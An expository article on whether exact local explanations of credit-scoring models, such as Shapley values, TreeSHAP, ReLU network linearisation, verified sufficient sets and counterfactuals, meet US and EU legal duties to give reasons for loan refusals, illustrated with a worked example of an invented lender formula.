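# Whether exact local explanations of AI outputs satisfy legal duties to explain

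## Explaining a refusal made by a computer

In many places, an organisation that uses a computer model to help decide about a person must legally tell that person the reasons for its decision. The United States has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. The European Union regulates automated decisions in general, and its newer laws on artificial intelligence and consumer credit add to these duties. Meanwhile, the models have become harder to understand. Creditors long relied on scorecards that a clerk could add up by hand. Some now use machine learning models, which a computer fits to past data and whose formulas no loan officer could follow.

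Some techniques break a single model result into contributions from each piece of information about the person. Many of them only estimate these contributions, but others produce "exact" explanations, which are computed from the model itself with no approximation error. Whether an exact explanation satisfies a legal duty to explain depends on what exactness guarantees, what each law requires, and what a refused person can do with the explanation.

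Exact explanations appeal to lenders because they seem to remove a concern about approximation raised by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the federal rules on consumer lending. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency told creditors that complexity was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. It added in an endnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. The statute and official commentary behind it stayed in force, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, so the concern remains.

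### From application to letter

Take a person who applies for a loan. The applicant has 2 years of credit history, uses 60% of the limit on existing credit cards, and earns 30 thousand a year. The lender gets the income from the application form and the other two figures from a credit report, a file that a credit bureau compiles from other lenders' records. These three numbers are the inputs. The model is the rule that turns inputs into a result, and this (invented) lender's model fits on one line:

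Score = 600 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used + 1 × income in thousands

For this applicant, the model output is 600 + 20 − 120 + 30 = 530. This is 30 points short of the lender's pass mark of 560, so the lender refuses the loan and sends a letter.

The letter has to give some account of what happened, and that account could be general or specific to the applicant. A general account would describe how the model treats everyone, such as that each extra percentage point of card use lowers any applicant's score by two points. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls this a global explanation and contrasts it with a local explanation, which applies to a given case. An account of why this applicant scored 530 is a local explanation.

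An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. To produce one, somebody has to settle a question that is easy to overlook. How much did using 60% of the card limit cost the applicant? Set beside a person who owes nothing on any card, 120 points. Set beside a person who uses 40%, only 40 points. The reference case or group in such a comparison is the baseline. Suppose the lender takes as its baseline an applicant with 5 years of history, 40% card use and an income of 40 thousand, who would score 610:

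| Input | Applicant | Baseline | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 2 | 5 | −30 |
| Percentage of card limit used | 60 | 40 | −40 |
| Income in thousands | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Score | 530 | 610 | −80 |

Each input's contribution is the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, multiplied by that input's weight in the formula. The three contributions add up to the entire 80-point gap. The arithmetic is simple because the formula only adds up weighted inputs. In many machine learning models, the effect of one input depends on the value of another, so an explanation technique must divide their joint effect between them. A common way to do this is to use Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

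### The output and the decision

The lender refused the loan because the applicant's score of 530 was below the pass mark of 560, and its policy was to turn away everyone below that mark. If the lender had set the pass mark at 520, the applicant would have received the loan with the same score. The pass mark is not part of the formula, so the attribution does not include it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In lending, the decision can depend on more than the predicted score. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rule about notices of refusal, covers several such arrangements. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants whose record shows a bankruptcy, whatever their score. Some score applications first and then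 have an employee review those that pass. Others send only a middle band of scores to an employee. Suppose the applicant in the running example had scored 580 and the lender had refused because of an old bankruptcy. An exact attribution of the 580 would correctly explain the score, but it would not explain the refusal because the score had nothing to do with it.

Sometimes the score and the decision come from different companies. In the dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The referring Austrian court saw this as a clear sign that the information did not match the facts,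 because the actual profiling had led to the customer being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. Even an exact analysis of that score could not have explained the refusal.

A computer's output can also almost determine the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), discussing a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, describes lenders who drew so strongly on the agency's score that a poor one almost always led to refusal. In such cases, explaining the score largely explains the refusal. Technical work often assumes this kind of situation. Shanklin and colleagues, for example, consider only refusals that a model and its threshold produce without human intervention.

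### What an explanation is supposed to do

Lenders had a duty to give reasons before they used machine learning, and a case from 1980 shows the purposes of that duty more clearly than most recent ones. Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old with two sales jobs, applied for $12,000 of credit towards a BMW. The finance company, GMAC, obtained a credit report that wrongly listed one of the jobs as past employment and described an account in good standing with the retailer Sears as only a credit inquiry. A credit supervisor judged that Fischl's credit history was too short and included no monthly payments as large as those for the car would be. The refusal letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". In the space for information from outside sources, GMAC marked disclosure as inapplicable.

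Fischl sued and lost, then won on appeal. The Fifth Circuit, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), measured the letter against a 1976 Senate report on the law. The senators had expected three benefits from a duty to give reasons. Creditors who know they must explain themselves would be less inclined to discriminate. Rejected applicants would learn where their credit status fell short. And where a creditor had acted on wrong information, the applicant would have a chance to put it right. The court found that GMAC's letter defeated all three, since Fischl could not use it to improve the application, correct the record or guard against discrimination. (A local bank lent Fischl the $12,000 shortly afterwards, at a lower rate of interest.)

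*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a technical paper on explanations for consumers, lists the American aims as anti-discrimination, rectification of errors and recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable. It gives the European aim as contesting the decision or asking for human review. The CJEU likewise says that the main purpose of the information provided under the European right is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. Lay participants in workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) drew the same distinctions. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." But participants also saw that a good explanation might show there was nothing to appeal, and that sometimes a person has "a need for improvement".

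One explanation may not serve all of these purposes at once, as the applicant in the running example shows. Suppose first that every figure in the file is right. It is then useful to know that cutting card use from 60% to 45% would bring the score to exactly 560. This helps with the next application but gives no ground for challenging the last one, because the lender applied its rule correctly to correct data. Now suppose that the credit bureau made a mistake and true card use is 40%. The correct score is 570, the lender should have approved the loan, and advice about paying down the cards is irrelevant. The attribution is −30, −40 and −10 in both cases. It is exact for the inputs on file, but the applicant has to find out by other means whether those inputs are true. A letter that discloses the 60% makes this easy, while one that only lists "card use" among the reasons at least gives the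 applicant somewhere to look.

Even that limited help can fail when inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to a model's measure of default risk, while neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-type method splits the joint effect evenly, so history and card use get 2 each, and a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bureau got that figure wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by what each would change on its own does not solve the problem, as Shanklin and colleagues concede. Where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty,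 fixing only one changes nothing, so such a ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

Requiring lenders to give reasons is also meant to discourage discrimination, partly by influencing what they put in their models before anyone applies. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this pressure works mainly against direct discrimination, where a creditor treats people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The example applicant's attribution would expose that, since a protected characteristic in the formula would have its own row in the table. It would not show whether "years of credit history" disadvantages some groups, such as recent immigrants, more than others. That requires comparing results across many applicants, which a refused person cannot do with only their own letter.

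Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why these purposes differ. Recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation aims to reverse a past one and so requires information that gives the person a sufficient basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it. Huang and Grote separate both from justification, which concerns whether the organisation should be using the model on anyone at all. Justification also places the burden of proof on developers and deploying organisations, which must show from the model's overall track record that it is reliable, whereas the affected person is left to detect errors in an individual decision. A complaint that two points per percentage point of card use is too harsh therefore belongs under justification, and no local explanation contains the evidence to settle it.

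Explanations may not serve these purposes well in practice. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports the criticism that American refusal notices are rarely actionable or easy for consumers to use. These notices have been in use for decades, mostly for decisions that did not involve complex models.

### The duties, and three claims about them

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through Regulation B, requires a creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an adverse action notice stating the specific principal reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a creditor that used a credit score to disclose it, along with the key factors that counted against the consumer. Colorado's own law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

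In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment.

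A lender that says it can explain its refusals might be making any of three claims. The claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the attribution is true of the model. It is mathematical, and anyone with the formula and the baseline can check it in a minute for the applicant in the running example.

Whether an exact explanation meets the legal text depends on the wording of each law. Under the CFPB commentary, a notice may list a factor such as "length of residence" without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so an American lender can comply without disclosing how much any factor contributed. The CJEU, however, has held that a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) cannot satisfy the GDPR merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula. Such a formula would describe the model accurately, but the court found it not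 concise or intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

The most ambitious claim is that the explanation makes the decision-maker answerable, meaning that the applicant, a regulator or a court can use it to make the lender defend or change the decision. Górski doubts that technical explanations achieve this, arguing that they often leave people with nothing they can act on and that a right to explanation worth having must include a legal justification of the result as well as a technical account. The table for the running applicant, for example, accounts for the full 80-point difference between the applicant and the baseline, but it does not show why the lender should deduct two points per percentage point of card use or set the pass mark at 560.

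## What "exact" means in a local explanation

A lender has to settle what an attribution measures before it can claim that the attribution is true of its model. One technique divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the inputs, while another measures how the score would respond to a small change in an input. Either kind of explanation is exact if it is computed from the model itself and fully meets the technique's own definition. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) set a stricter standard by requiring an explanation of a whole neural network to be mathematically equivalent to the network.

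### Scorecards

The simplest exact explanation in lending comes from the traditional scorecard. The lender sorts each input into bands, such as card use between 40% and 60%, and each band earns a fixed number of points. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the formula:

Points = offset + the sum, over all inputs, of (factor × β × W)

W is a number that summarises how well past borrowers in the applicant's band repaid, and β is the weight a statistical fit gives to that input. The offset and factor only convert the result to a convenient scale. If the lender wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, the factor is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 28.9. A refused applicant can learn which bands brought the total below the pass mark and by how much, with "zero approximation error", as the chapter puts it.

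The one-line model in the running example works the same way without the bands. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, uses the same calculation that gave −30, −40 and −10 for the applicant. The calculation also works for models in which each input has a curved effect, provided that the model adds the effects together. Each input's contribution is then its effect at the applicant's value minus its effect at the baseline value. Since no input's effect depends on another input, nobody has to decide how to divide a joint effect. However, these models are less flexible. A scorecard cannot treat the combination of a short history and heavy card use as worse than their separate effects added together, unless its designer creates a joint band for them.

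### A penalty that depends on two inputs

Suppose that the lender wants its model to do exactly that, and adds a rule:

Score = 600 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used + 1 × income in thousands − 40 if history is under 3 years and card use is above 50%

The applicant, with 2 years of history and 60% card use, meets both conditions, so the score falls from 530 to 490. The baseline applicant meets neither and still scores 610. The gap between them grows from 80 points to 120, and someone has to decide how much of the extra 40 to attribute to each input.

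One approach is to remove the unfavourable features one at a time. Replacing the applicant's 2 years of history with the baseline's 5 would restore all 40 points, and so would replacing 60% card use with 40%. Both statements are correct, but the two effects add up to 80 points when the penalty is only 40. *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, which sells machine learning models to lenders, rejects this "drop one" technique because it cannot account for interactions between inputs.

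### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The same method can divide a joint effect among a model's inputs. It starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. The −40 penalty applies only once both history and card use have switched, so whichever switches second receives all of it. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each receives −20 on average.

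Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general formula for an input i in a model with d inputs:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every set S of other inputs, of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, minus the baseline output, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

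Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference receive the same contribution.
- An input that never makes a difference receives zero.
- If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

The penalty shows why only one set of contributions can meet these conditions. Income has no effect on the penalty, so it must receive zero. History and card use have interchangeable roles, so they must split the −40 equally, at −20 each. The last condition then lets the lender add these amounts to the contributions from the rest of the formula. Shapley's general proof works the same way, because any v can be broken down into all-or-nothing pieces like this one.

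| Input | From the original formula | From the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | −30 | −20 | −50 |
| Percentage of card limit used | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| Income in thousands | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | −80 | −40 | −120 |

Nair and colleagues adapted a version called Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi had proposed in 2020, to credit refusals. It compares the refused applicant with one chosen reference applicant whom the lender would accept. To calculate it, the lender runs the model on mixtures of the two. With income held at 30 thousand, the example model gives 490 for the applicant, 560 with the baseline's history, 570 with the baseline's card use and 600 with both. The contribution of history is the average of its effect at the applicant's card use and its effect at the baseline's card use:

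½ × [(490 − 560) + (570 − 600)] = −50

The calculation contains no approximation, but some of the mixtures may describe combinations of traits that almost no one has. Nair and colleagues warn that when two inputs are highly correlated, a mixture can fall outside the range of the data, where the model is unreliable. They suggest treating such inputs as a single input. The contributions add up exactly even when a mixture is unrealistic, so checking the sum does not reveal the problem.

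The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Three inputs require 8 runs of the model, and 20 inputs require more than a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists several types of model with such shortcuts, including linear models, decision trees and Gaussian processes. An explainer that can only query a model from outside usually samples some of the orders and estimates the average.

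### Shapley values for decision trees

A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether card use is above 50%, to an endpoint that holds a number. Many credit models add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Lundberg and colleagues published TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values without trying every combination of inputs. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of endpoints and the square of the trees' depth.

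Shortcuts like this let companies market their explanations as exact to lenders worried about the CFPB's warning on approximation. In its white paper, Zest AI cites Lundberg's work on trees and states that Shapley-based methods are "not based on model approximations". That is correct for an exact algorithm, but the result still depends on how the algorithm treats an input before setting it to the applicant's value.

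The most common version of TreeSHAP has no single baseline applicant. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the algorithm as following both branches when the tree tests a missing input, and weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it. The explanation therefore depends on the order of the splits. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that the method can explain two equivalent trees differently.

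Suppose that among 100 past borrowers, 20 had short histories, 40 had heavy card use and 16 had both. One tree splits on history first and another splits on card use first, but both impose the penalty on the same people. When the algorithm is given only the applicant's short history, it follows the first tree to the 20 borrowers with short histories. Of these, 16 had heavy card use, so the expected penalty is 32 points. In the second tree, the algorithm reaches the card-use split first and uses the overall share of 40%, so the expected penalty is 16 points. The contributions of history and card use are −28.8 and −4.8 for the first tree, but −16.8 each for the second. Both pairs add up to −33.6, because the applicant's penalty is 33.6 points larger than the average among past borrowers. An applicant could therefore receive different leading reasons from two trees that give everyone the same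 score.

A smaller complication is that computers round numbers as they calculate. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* reports that Linear TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm, is exact in theory but numerically unstable. Recent work uses numerical integration instead. The result in *QuadraSHAP* is exact with enough integration points, however many inputs the model has.

### Linear formulas inside neural networks

Many neural networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Engineers call these rectified linear units, or ReLUs. For any one applicant, each unit is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, everything that remains in the network is multiplication and addition, so the entire network collapses into one linear formula:

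Output = w × x + b, where w = W(L) D(L) W(L−1) … D(1) W(0)

In this formula, x is the list of inputs, each W is the table of weights between two layers, and each D has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The constant b combines the network's fixed terms in a similar way. Everyone whose inputs produce the same on-off pattern has the same formula. Chu and colleagues proved that these inputs lie in a single region of the input space with flat boundaries.

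A ReLU network cannot produce a sudden jump, but it can imitate the 40-point penalty with a very steep ramp. The applicant is well past the ramp, where the formula is:

Score = 560 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × percentage of card limit used + 1 × income in thousands

This gives exactly 490. The penalty is now part of the constant, which is 560 instead of 600. The penalty's slope is 0 for both history and card use, because a slightly longer history or slightly lower card use would not remove it.

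The formula holds only within its region. Cutting card use to 45% is enough to gain the missing 70 points, because the penalty ends at 50%, but an applicant relying on the formula would conclude that they had to cut it by 35 percentage points, to 25%. OpenBox, the method developed by Chu and colleagues, also reports the region's boundaries, which here would reveal the two thresholds.

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into banking. Two of its five authors worked at Wells Fargo. The researchers trained a network with four layers of 40 units on home equity credit line data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. The network had 7,423 separate formulas for roughly 7,900 training applicants, so nearly every applicant had their own. Each formula applied to one region of the input data, and 98.2% of the regions held either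 a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome. Every formula reproduced the network's output perfectly, but the researchers called the reliability of those from such small regions questionable.

To remedy this, they merged neighbouring regions with similar formulas and fitted a new formula to each merged group. On the FICO data this left one formula, an ordinary logistic regression. Over 100 repeated runs, the merged models predicted slightly better than the original networks. In a case study on home loans, merging reduced a small network's 62 regions to three, again with slightly better predictions. The three groups corresponded roughly to borrowers of high, middle and low credit quality. For the weakest group, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

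The formulas produced by merging describe the merged model exactly, but they only approximate the original network. A lender that wants to use them to give exact explanations would also have to score applicants with the merged model.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) later extended the method to convolutional networks, which often process images, and to networks for graph-structured data. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds its formulas from only some of the units that are on. This can separate the considerations for a result from those against it.

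A related technique, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the applicant:

Contribution = (applicant's value − baseline value) × average slope of the output for that input along the line

These contributions also add up to the full gap. Zest AI uses the technique to explain neural networks. In the running example, card use passes 50% halfway along the line, while history drops below 3 years two-thirds of the way along. The penalty only begins at that later point, when history crosses its threshold, so history receives the full −40 and card use receives nothing. (Software usually adds up slopes at a limited number of points, which makes the computed version an approximation.)

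### Inputs that are enough for a refusal

Attributions divide a score among the inputs. Another kind of explanation concerns only the result (refusal or approval) and identifies a set of inputs sufficient to guarantee it. A set is sufficient if every case that matches the applicant on those inputs gets the same result, whatever values the other inputs take within a permitted range.

Suppose history may vary by 1 year, card use by 10 percentage points and income by 10 thousand. Card use of 60% is then sufficient for refusal under the model with the penalty, because the most favourable permitted values of the other inputs, 3 years and 40 thousand, raise the score only to 550. A history of 2 years and an income of 30 thousand are also sufficient together, because the most favourable permitted card use, 50%, again gives 550. Neither the history nor the income is sufficient alone.

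The pair of history and income is *subset-minimal*, meaning that removing either input would destroy the guarantee. Card use alone is also *cardinally minimal*, meaning that no smaller set gives the guarantee. A common search procedure starts with all the inputs and discards each one that the guarantee doesn't need. It ends with history and income if it tests card use first, and with card use otherwise. The guarantee also depends on the permitted range. If history could vary by 2 years instead of 1, the score could reach 560 and card use would no longer be sufficient.

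To prove sufficiency, researchers use a verifier, a program that proves what a network does across a whole range of input values without relying on samples. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that process each input separately and add up the results. The smallest sufficient sets averaged 3.76 inputs on a credit dataset and 5.59 on the FICO data. The discard procedure, which works through the inputs in a fixed order, kept 12.42 and 15.60 on average.

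They also tried checking 1,000 evenly spaced values in place of each proof. This took seconds instead of minutes and produced even smaller sets, averaging about 3 inputs. But the verifier showed that only 31% of those sets on the credit data and 25% on the FICO data were sufficient. A lender relying on the samples would have given short explanations whose guarantee was usually false.

Interactions like the penalty make the search for the smallest set much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that even when each interaction involves only a few inputs, the worst case requires a number of verifier queries that grows exponentially, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. They found two ways around this:

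- If the interacting inputs fall into small separate groups, their method still finds the smallest sufficient set. On average it needed 31% of the inputs on a German credit dataset and 21% on the FICO data, while the discard procedure kept more than half on both.
- Otherwise, they use a stricter definition. When two interactions share an input, each may assume its own worst value for it, even though a real applicant could have only one value. This makes the check easier. The resulting sets are truly sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

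Verifiers remain a bottleneck because, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge, they do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For general networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) aims for the weaker goal of finding a set of inputs from which no single input can be removed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) includes a category for inputs whose influence the verifier could not determine.

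### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to approval, and the most useful one is usually the smallest. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, define this as the alternative case with the lowest cost among all those that the model would approve and that are realistic and achievable. A typical cost is:

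Cost = the sum, over all inputs, of (weight × size of the change)

With the penalty in place, the applicant could reach exactly 560 by cutting card use to 45% or by waiting until the credit history is 5 years long. Which change is smaller depends on how much a year of waiting counts relative to a percentage point of card use, which the formula does not specify. Cutting card use is the smaller change if a year counts as much as 10 percentage points, but waiting is smaller if a year counts as much as 4.

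These counterfactuals are the same with and without the penalty, since either change also removes it. An applicant who received only this advice could not tell that the rule existed. The penalty does affect the income counterfactual, raising the income the applicant would need from 60 thousand to 100 thousand.

Methods with guarantees existed before 2025. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) presented one for neural networks, and *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presented one for tree ensembles. Khouna and colleagues have since built a faster search for tree ensembles, using the fact that a tree compares an input with only a limited number of thresholds. If no tree has a threshold between 41% and 49% card use, the search can treat that interval as a single value without losing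 accuracy. Across ten datasets, two of them about credit, it performed best overall among the exact methods they compared.

Searches that don't guarantee the smallest change can recommend one much larger than necessary. Khouna and colleagues cite cases in which the recommended change was more than ten times larger than it needed to be. Such advice would still work if followed, but it could make approval seem unattainable. Even a provably smallest change may not be the best one in practice. *FOCUS* (2019), which presents an earlier method for trees, describes its solution as optimal "purely from an algorithmic perspective", because the easiest change for a real person depends on the circumstances.

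### Stand-in models

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a different approach. It invents many cases similar to the applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The fit minimises:

The sum, over the invented cases, of closeness to the applicant × (model output − stand-in output)²

A further term usually keeps the formula short. The explanation consists of the weights in the stand-in formula.

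Chu and colleagues compared LIME with their exact method on networks that classified pictures of clothing, using 600 test images for each of two tasks. LIME's approximations gave somewhat different predictions from the network that separated ankle boots from bags, and very different ones from the network that separated coats from pullovers. Some of the probabilities LIME's approximations predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The exact method's formulas gave the same predictions as the networks on every image.

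The user of LIME also has to choose how quickly an invented case's influence on the fit declines with its distance from the applicant, and the textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* notes that there is no standard choice. If all the invented cases have histories under 3 years and card use above 50%, the 40-point penalty is constant among them and LIME gives it no weight. If the cases spread across the thresholds, LIME gives the penalty some weight, and the amount depends on the spread. Nair and colleagues add that a straight-line fit near the applicant does not explain a refusal when the accepted reference applicant is far away.

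LIME is inexact in this way because it fits a straight line to the model, not simply because it uses samples. More samples only identify the best line for the chosen neighbourhood, and that line may still describe the model badly. KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, also fits a weighted linear formula to sampled cases, but its weights ensure that using every combination of inputs would give the Shapley values exactly. More samples therefore bring its result closer to a quantity defined on the model itself.

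### Fidelity to the model

The techniques give these results for the 40-point penalty alone, with a baseline of 5 years of history and 40% card use:

| Technique | What it measures | History | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | Points restored when only this input takes its baseline value | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley values | Average change when this input switches to the applicant's value, over all orders | −20 | −20 |
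| Local slope | Change in the penalty per small change in this input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Change due to this input along a straight line from baseline to applicant | −40 | 0 |

All of these are correct. A lender that reports −20 for card use and an auditor who calculates 0 can both be right, because they measured different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose that anyone who publishes an attribution also report the choices behind it.

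A local explanation is therefore exact if it is faithful to the model under a chosen definition. It can be exact even when the inputs are false, as the example of the credit bureau's mistake showed.

Exactness does not depend on how well the model predicts. The German credit model for which Refaeli and colleagues computed their smallest sufficient sets classified only 72.5% of test cases correctly. Their proofs concern what the model predicts, so they are just as valid for the 27.5% it got wrong. If such a model wrongly classed someone as a bad risk, that person could receive a valid proof that two or three facts in their file were enough to produce that classification.

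## Why exact attributions can disagree

An exact attribution depends on its baseline, and a lender has several reasonable baselines. The original one-line formula, without the 40-point penalty, gives the applicant a score of 530. Suppose the average across all the lender's applicants is 10 years of credit history, 40% card use and an income of 50 thousand, which gives a score of 670, while the average for applicants at the pass mark is 3 years, 45% and 20 thousand, which gives 560.

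| Input | Applicant | Contribution against all applicants | Contribution against applicants at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 2 | −80 | −10 |
| Percentage of card limit used | 60 | −40 | −30 |
| Income in thousands | 30 | −20 | +10 |
| Total | | −140 | −30 |

Both sets of contributions add up exactly. The short history is the main reason for the low score when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but card use is the main reason, and history matters much less, when the comparison is with applicants at the pass mark. The contribution of income changes sign because this applicant earns less than the average applicant but more than the average person at the pass mark. A lender could defend either comparison, since the official commentary on the US rule describes a way to select reasons using each.

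Lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with a reference person who has near-perfect values on every input, but Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They argue that the reference most favourable to the applicant is the nearest point at which the lender would approve. If the lender looks for that point by changing card use alone, the reference is a person with 2 years of history, 45% card use and an income of 30 thousand. Card use then receives the whole 30-point shortfall, and the other inputs receive zero. But each refused applicant gets a different reference, which a lender may find hard to explain to customers.

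### Inputs that move together

Calculating Shapley values requires choosing what to give the model in place of an "absent" input, one that has not yet switched to the applicant's value. The *interventional* approach takes absent values from the baseline, regardless of the known inputs. The *conditional* approach uses the values expected given the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, and give age, length of time as a customer and account balance as examples of credit inputs that tend to be correlated.

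Suppose that history and income always rise together among this lender's applicants. Everyone with 2 years of history earns 30 thousand, everyone with 10 years earns 50 thousand, and card use is unrelated to either history or income. Measured against all applicants, the interventional contributions are still −80 for history, −40 for card use and −20 for income.

Under the conditional approach, learning that the applicant has 2 years of history also reveals the income of 30 thousand, so the expected score falls by 100 points at once. Learning the income first has the same effect because it reveals the history. Whichever feature comes first gets the full −100 points and the other gets zero, so each averages −50. Income moves from last place to joint first with history, ahead of card use at −40.

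If the lender dropped income from the formula, history alone would contribute −80. The conditional approach would split this into −40 for history and −40 for income, although the model no longer used income. A lender that based its letter on that attribution could tell the applicant that low income was a reason for the refusal, even though a pay rise could not change the score.

The interventional approach avoids this, but it scores the unrealistic mixtures of traits that Nair and colleagues warned about. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional values where the correlation is built into the data, such as when one input is calculated from another.

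### Scores, probabilities and decisions

An attribution can divide up the score, the probability of repayment that the score represents, or the approval itself. Suppose that the odds of repayment double with every 20 points and that a score of 530 means even odds. The applicant then has a 50% chance of repaying, compared with about 99% for the average applicant. These are the Shapley values against the average of all applicants, again with the original formula:

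| What the attribution divides | History | Card use | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | −80 | −40 | −20 |
| Probability of repayment, in percentage points | −26 | −15 | −8 |
| Approval (1 for yes, 0 for no) | −½ | −½ | 0 |

History has a slightly smaller share in the probability row than in the score row. The same number of points changes the probability far more near even odds than near certainty, so an input has a larger effect on the probability if it switches late. The ranking of the inputs stays the same here, but it can change if inputs interact or if the baseline is a varied group of people.

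The approval row differs more. The short history alone lowers the average applicant's score from 670 to 590, and the heavy card use alone lowers it to 630. Both scores still pass, but the two factors together lower the score to 550, which fails. Income never changes whether the applicant passes, so its attribution is zero, even though it lowered the applicant's score by 20 points.

Nair and colleagues prefer to explain the logarithm of the odds, because developers usually fit credit models on that scale and the models are simpler there. Methods are also harder to compare when their results are in different units. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations before and after sorting a numeric input into bands. Its results for SHAP (a family of Shapley-based methods) are in units of probability, while those for LIME are weights per standard deviation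 of the input, so the study converts both to shares of the total before comparing their sizes.

### How finely to divide the inputs

Measured against the first baseline in the running example (5 years, 40% and 40 thousand), card use lowered the applicant's score by 40 points and history lowered it by 30. If the lender had recorded the use of two cards as separate inputs, each responsible for 20 of those points, history would be the largest single reason, although the score and the applicant's finances would be the same.

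Nair and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulated credit card portfolio. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 86%. The largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31.3% of the gap) and the total amount overdue (28.9%), followed by the length of credit history (26.5%). A separate count of more serious delays added 16.6%. These three measures of late payment were highly correlated, so the researchers merged them into one input, along with other groups of similar inputs. Late payment then accounted for 75.7% and length of history for 30.2%. (The shares exceed 100% because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour.)

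Before the merger, a letter with room for two reasons would have listed late payment twice. Afterwards, it would have listed late payment and a short credit history, which is more informative for the applicant. The arithmetic is correct in both versions.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

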